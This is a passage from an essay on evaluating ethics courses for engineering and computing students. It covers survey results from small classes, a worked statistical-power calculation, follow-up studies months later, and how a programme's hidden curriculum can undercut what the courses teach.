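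In the third module, students practised intervening. They analysed published opinion pieces, then each wrote one of about 750 words on a problem in their own field. Each piece gave evidence, replied to likely objections and named a person or body that should act. The following week, students studied real whistleblowers, legal protections and the personal risks, and groups planned how they would report several invented cases of wrongdoing. Many of the master's students in *Left on their Own* lacked this knowledge.

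After the course, students were significantly more likely to say they worried about how advancing technology affects Americans' privacy and security. Other answers mostly moved in the direction the teachers wanted, but not significantly. Puzzlingly, students agreed more strongly than before that their discipline "emphasizes the social responsibilities of engineers", even though the course had taught them how engineering neglects those responsibilities. Cech and Finelli count this as progress, but students may have been thinking of the professional code or of the engineering course they had just taken.

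In anonymous comments, one student wrote, "Now I know how to 'be' a whistleblower." Another had felt undervalued or dramatic when raising social questions in technical discussions, and now thought it was fine to raise them. The second comment is about a norm. A seven-week class in which everyone raises such questions could plausibly change a student's idea of what is normal, but it is less clear whether that change would last on a team where nobody else raises them.

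### What a class of sixteen can reveal

With so few students, the survey could detect only large changes. Suppose that each student's answer to a question changes by some amount over the course, and that these changes have a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale. The standard error of the average change is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of students, which is 1 ÷ √16, or 0.25. For a group of 16, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.13 standard errors either way:

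2.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53 points

An average rise of 0.4 would have a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the teachers couldn't tell whether the course had no effect or a large one. If the true change were half a point, they would find a significant result only about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of finding one, the true change would have to be about three-quarters of a point, which is more than twice the largest change in any belief in the Northeastern study.

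The same assumption gives a rough idea of how precise the other studies could be.

| Study | People compared | 95% margin either way (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Field, one text against the control | about 22 and 22 | 0.61 |
| Cech and Finelli, before and after | 16 | 0.53 |
| Kopec and colleagues, before and after | 189 | 0.14 |
| Bao, one appeal against no text | about 530 and 530 | 0.12 |

The margins shrink if people change by more similar amounts. With a standard deviation of half a point, the margin at Michigan would be about 0.27. A class of 16 can still be worth studying for the comments, or as a pilot for a larger trial. Several universities could also teach the same course and combine their results, though they would need about 385 students in total to bring the margin down to a tenth of a point with a standard deviation of 1.

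A larger sample wouldn't correct for the fact that the students volunteered. Cech and Finelli argue that students who chose the elective probably cared more than average about public welfare, so a compulsory course might produce larger changes. That could be true, since people who already agree have less opinion left to change. But volunteers also do the reading and want to be persuaded, while a compulsory course might harden the opinions of students who resent ethics classes.

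### Months later

A course's effect matters little if it disappears by the next term. McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Computing*, studied first-year computing students who all learned about bias, privacy, tracking and the social effects of data collection. One group also discussed these subjects with other students throughout the course. The researchers interviewed students again eight months later.

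The students recognised that technology can expose people to different risks because of their race, gender and, to some extent, age. They had more trouble working out who was responsible for those risks and what to do about them. Over time, they tended to remember and use ethics closely related to their own identity. McDonald and colleagues conclude that empathy has limits. They see value in formal student-led discussions, but also found that any chance for group discussion mattered to students' thinking.

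If students mostly keep the lessons that concern people like themselves, alignment may be hard to teach through empathy. Losing control of AI would threaten everyone, so no student has more of a personal connection to it than another. Teachers might do better to tie alignment to technical work that students will repeat, such as testing whether a model accepts correction.

Horton's team in Toronto followed students into internships and research jobs to ask whether the ethics modules had led them to learn more on their own and to recognise and deal with ethical issues at work. The team reports in its abstract that the results suggest a positive impact, but that the questions need further study. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* quotes a data engineer who recognised that personal data might have been collected unethically and handled it more carefully. Another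 student added accessibility features that nobody had asked for. Most evaluations don't record actions at work like these. But the programme chose which comments to publish, and asking students whether a module helped them encourages them to credit it. Employers' records of who raised a problem would be better evidence, if employers were willing to share them.

### A course against its surroundings

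Even if these courses change students for a term, the hidden curriculum could undo the change, because students spend far more time in settings that reward other things. Parts of that hidden curriculum appear in the courses themselves. At Toronto, the writing exercise in the contact-tracing modules counted for 1 per cent of the course grade. At Northeastern, the ethics teachers barely consulted the computing lecturers when preparing some modules, so students may have seen the subject come up only when a visitor taught it. At Michigan, Cech couldn't count the course towards her teaching load because it belonged to a different college of the university, a sign to any lecturer who heard about it that the university placed little value on such teaching.

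*Principles Matter* (Petelka, Finn and colleagues, 2022) reports a related difficulty in a computer security course of 138 students at the University of Washington. The researchers changed two assignments, added a class activity and ended with a panel of ethicists. They wanted students to see themselves as people who practise ethics, but found that the course encouraged this only weakly. Students were more likely to consider harm to marginalised groups if the principles they had been given told them to. Only 26 students shared their assignments and 20 answered the survey, so we don't know how the rest reacted. Still, a student who covers whatever the assignment lists has learned how to get a good mark, much as NeurIPS authors learned how to satisfy reviewers.

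Supporters of embedded ethics can answer that their modules are meant to change the hidden curriculum. If the person who teaches machine learning also helps to teach the ethics, and the exam includes it, students get the same message from the timetable, the grades and the lecturer. Toronto comes closest to this, because computer scientists and philosophers design and teach its modules together in every year of the degree. The programme counts over 10,000 enrolments a year, although one student may be counted several times. Cech and Finelli also want public welfare taught inside technical courses, and would make their own course compulsory as a first step.

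Nobody has shown which side is right, because no study has followed randomly chosen students from a course into different workplaces. A large department could run such a study by randomly choosing which sections of a machine learning course include a module on AI risk. A year later, it would give students from all the sections a realistic task in which a safety test fails shortly before a deadline. If the module makes students more likely to report the failure only when their employers welcome such reports, then it taught them something, but whether they use it depends on their workplace.
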